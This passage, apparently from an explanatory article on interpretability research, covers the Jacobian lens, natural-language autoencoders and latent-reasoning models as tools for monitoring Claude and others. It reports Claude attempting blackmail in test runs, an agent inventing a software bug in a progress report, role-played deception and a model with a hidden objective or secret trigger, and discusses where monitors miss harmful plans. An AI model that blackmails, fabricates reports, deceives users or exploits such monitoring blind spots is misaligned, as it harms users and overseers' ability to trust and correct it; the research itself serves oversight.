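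Nanda points out that removing these directions may just stop Claude from writing words such as "test", which could change what it does next. But about 52 of the 180 normal runs didn't mention a test either, and Claude didn't attempt blackmail in any of them. If only the written words mattered, it should have done so in about four. This suggests that the unspoken recognition had some effect, although the runs without a mention may have differed in other ways.

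A concept can also be present without controlling what a model does. In another experiment, the researchers made Claude begin its answer by choosing an option it disliked. The lens then showed "BUT", yet Claude went on to argue for that option in 88 percent of cases.

Using readouts as an automatic alarm is harder than using them to examine a suspicious transcript. Gurnee and colleagues scored how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation" at the start of Claude's turns. They compared these scores with those of a natural-language autoencoder, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions for signs that Claude suspected a test. A randomly chosen flagged position had a higher lens score than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85 percent of the time.

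Flagged positions are rare, so even a score that sounds this accurate can pick out far more unflagged positions than flagged ones. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 percent of the flagged positions also catches about 26 percent of the others. That amounts to 158 flagged positions and about 24,000 unflagged ones. Some of those 24,000 may be cases that the autoencoder missed, and using more words could improve the score, but a human reviewer would still need another way to narrow them down. Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

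### Training on reflections the model never writes

Training a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupts it can also change how it acts when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues call this method *counterfactual reflection training*. They started 10,000 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, stopped each one partway through and added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. They gave Claude a set of ethical principles, and it wrote an answer that applied them to the task. They then trained Claude to produce the same answer without the principles. The training covered only these answers, not the actions in the tasks.

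The researchers then tested Claude without asking it to reflect. In 27 cases, Claude had to write a short progress report after a transcript in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. In another 100 cases, Claude played a role, such as medical consultant, with hidden instructions to mislead the user. A grader scored the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest). The researchers then repeated the tests after removing the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", that had become more prominent during training.

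| Version of Claude | Invented bugs | Misleading roles |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the cases with invented bugs, removing the directions reversed 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement and had no effect on the untrained model. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on those concepts. The second test is less clear, because removing the directions raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the untrained model's by 0.10. More than half of the increase may therefore be unrelated to what the training added.

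Nanda likes the technique but doesn't think it reveals much about the J-space in particular, since researchers could have arrived at it from various theories of how language models work. The technique does show that training can put words such as "honest" into the lens's readouts. A readout full of such words is therefore not enough to show that a model is honest, and the change in what Claude wrote is the more important result.

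### What the readouts leave out

In the audits above, the word "fake" referred variously to search results that someone else had made up, a bug that Claude was making up, and the whole scenario. The lens shows the same word each time, even though the first meaning is reassuring and the second is alarming. Investigators could tell the meanings apart only because they also had the transcript.

The activations may still record who did what to whom, as Smolensky's tensor products do. But recovering this information from a tensor product requires the vectors for the roles, and nobody has a list of the roles a language model uses. Gurnee and colleagues cite a finding by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey that models represent a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person and in another format after the subject changes. When asked directly about the person, the models could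 use only the first format. Natural-language autoencoders can express relations in a sentence, but they make the most mistakes on specific details.

The lens misses concepts that no single token expresses. It also sometimes gives readouts that make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they are noise or concepts they fail to recognise.

An empty readout doesn't rule out a harmful plan, because practice could also keep reasoning out of the J-space. Claude can break lines at the right width without the character count appearing there, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become equally automatic after enough training.

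Natural-language autoencoders also miss information. For the model with the hidden objective, descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from an autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be impossible to describe in words. For example, a model with a secret trigger may be unable to verbalize the trigger even though other techniques can detect it.

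### Models that reason in vectors

Coconut and similar models leave no written reasoning to check, but their vectors could still contain recognisable steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) looked for such steps in Coconut and in CODI, a model that learns to reason in vectors by imitating a version of itself that reasons in writing.

One of their problems is to work out how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they scored Coconut's vectors against the vocabulary, 30, 40 and 70 ranked first at successive points. In the four models they tested, they found a complete set of expected steps in 65 to 93 percent of correctly answered maths problems. In a control, they looked for the steps of five unrelated problems and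 found at least one complete set only 2 to 8 percent of the time.

The higher figures depend on a generous rule that lets the search take starting numbers such as 10 and 3 from the question. The rule is reasonable if the vectors mainly store results, since the model can look up the starting numbers in the question. When those numbers also had to appear in the vectors, the best model's score fell from 93 to 65 percent, and the other three models' scores fell to between 8 and 17 percent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed accordingly. When every such check had to succeed, they could confirm a full chain of steps in 67 percent of the best model's correct answers.

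A vector may be readable yet play no part in the network's reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with a control that used fixed vectors and fed nothing back. The control's activations contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. They also matched the pattern that had looked like a search of several paths in Coconut. The pattern alone therefore can't show that feeding vectors back produces a search.

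They then removed the thought vectors and measured the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Maths, with vectors | Maths, without | Search, with vectors | Search, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 30.8 | 39.1 | 96.0 | 91.8 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Control without feedback | 26.4 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

Coconut and CODI needed their vectors for maths but not for the search problems. The version of Coconut with mixed training stages did better at maths without its vectors, but they still affected its output when present. Aswal and colleagues ran the models on one maths problem and inserted activations from another. In all three models that feed vectors back, inserting the full set of thought vectors moved the output further towards the other problem's answer than inserting the activations from that problem's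 text did. So a model can use its vectors when they are present, even if it can reach an answer another way without them.

Researchers can also design a model so that its vectors are easier to read. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model with a separate decoder that turns its vectors into written steps. The decoded text contained every expected intermediate result, in order, for about half of the questions. When the researchers edited a question to change an intermediate value, the decoded steps usually contained the new value, and the answer followed those steps far more often than in the comparison models.

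These results come mostly from small models that learned from written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their vectors still resemble words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same methods may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors from the start. There is already some evidence that vectors can lose this resemblance. Aswal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wei and colleagues in which training with more vectors could become unstable, and the vectors grew more alike and moved away from those for words.

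Nanda also expects that extensive training in latent reasoning could move a model's vectors away from human language. This would fit his explanation of why the lens works, since a model that reasons through long chains of vectors has to output words less often.

Drift would affect some methods more than others. The Jacobian lens depends on a link between activations and the vocabulary, so it would probably get worse as that link weakened. A probe needs only labelled examples, and a sparse autoencoder needs only activations, so both could still find structure in vectors that no longer resembled words. But people would have to work out what that structure meant, which could be hard if no existing word described it.
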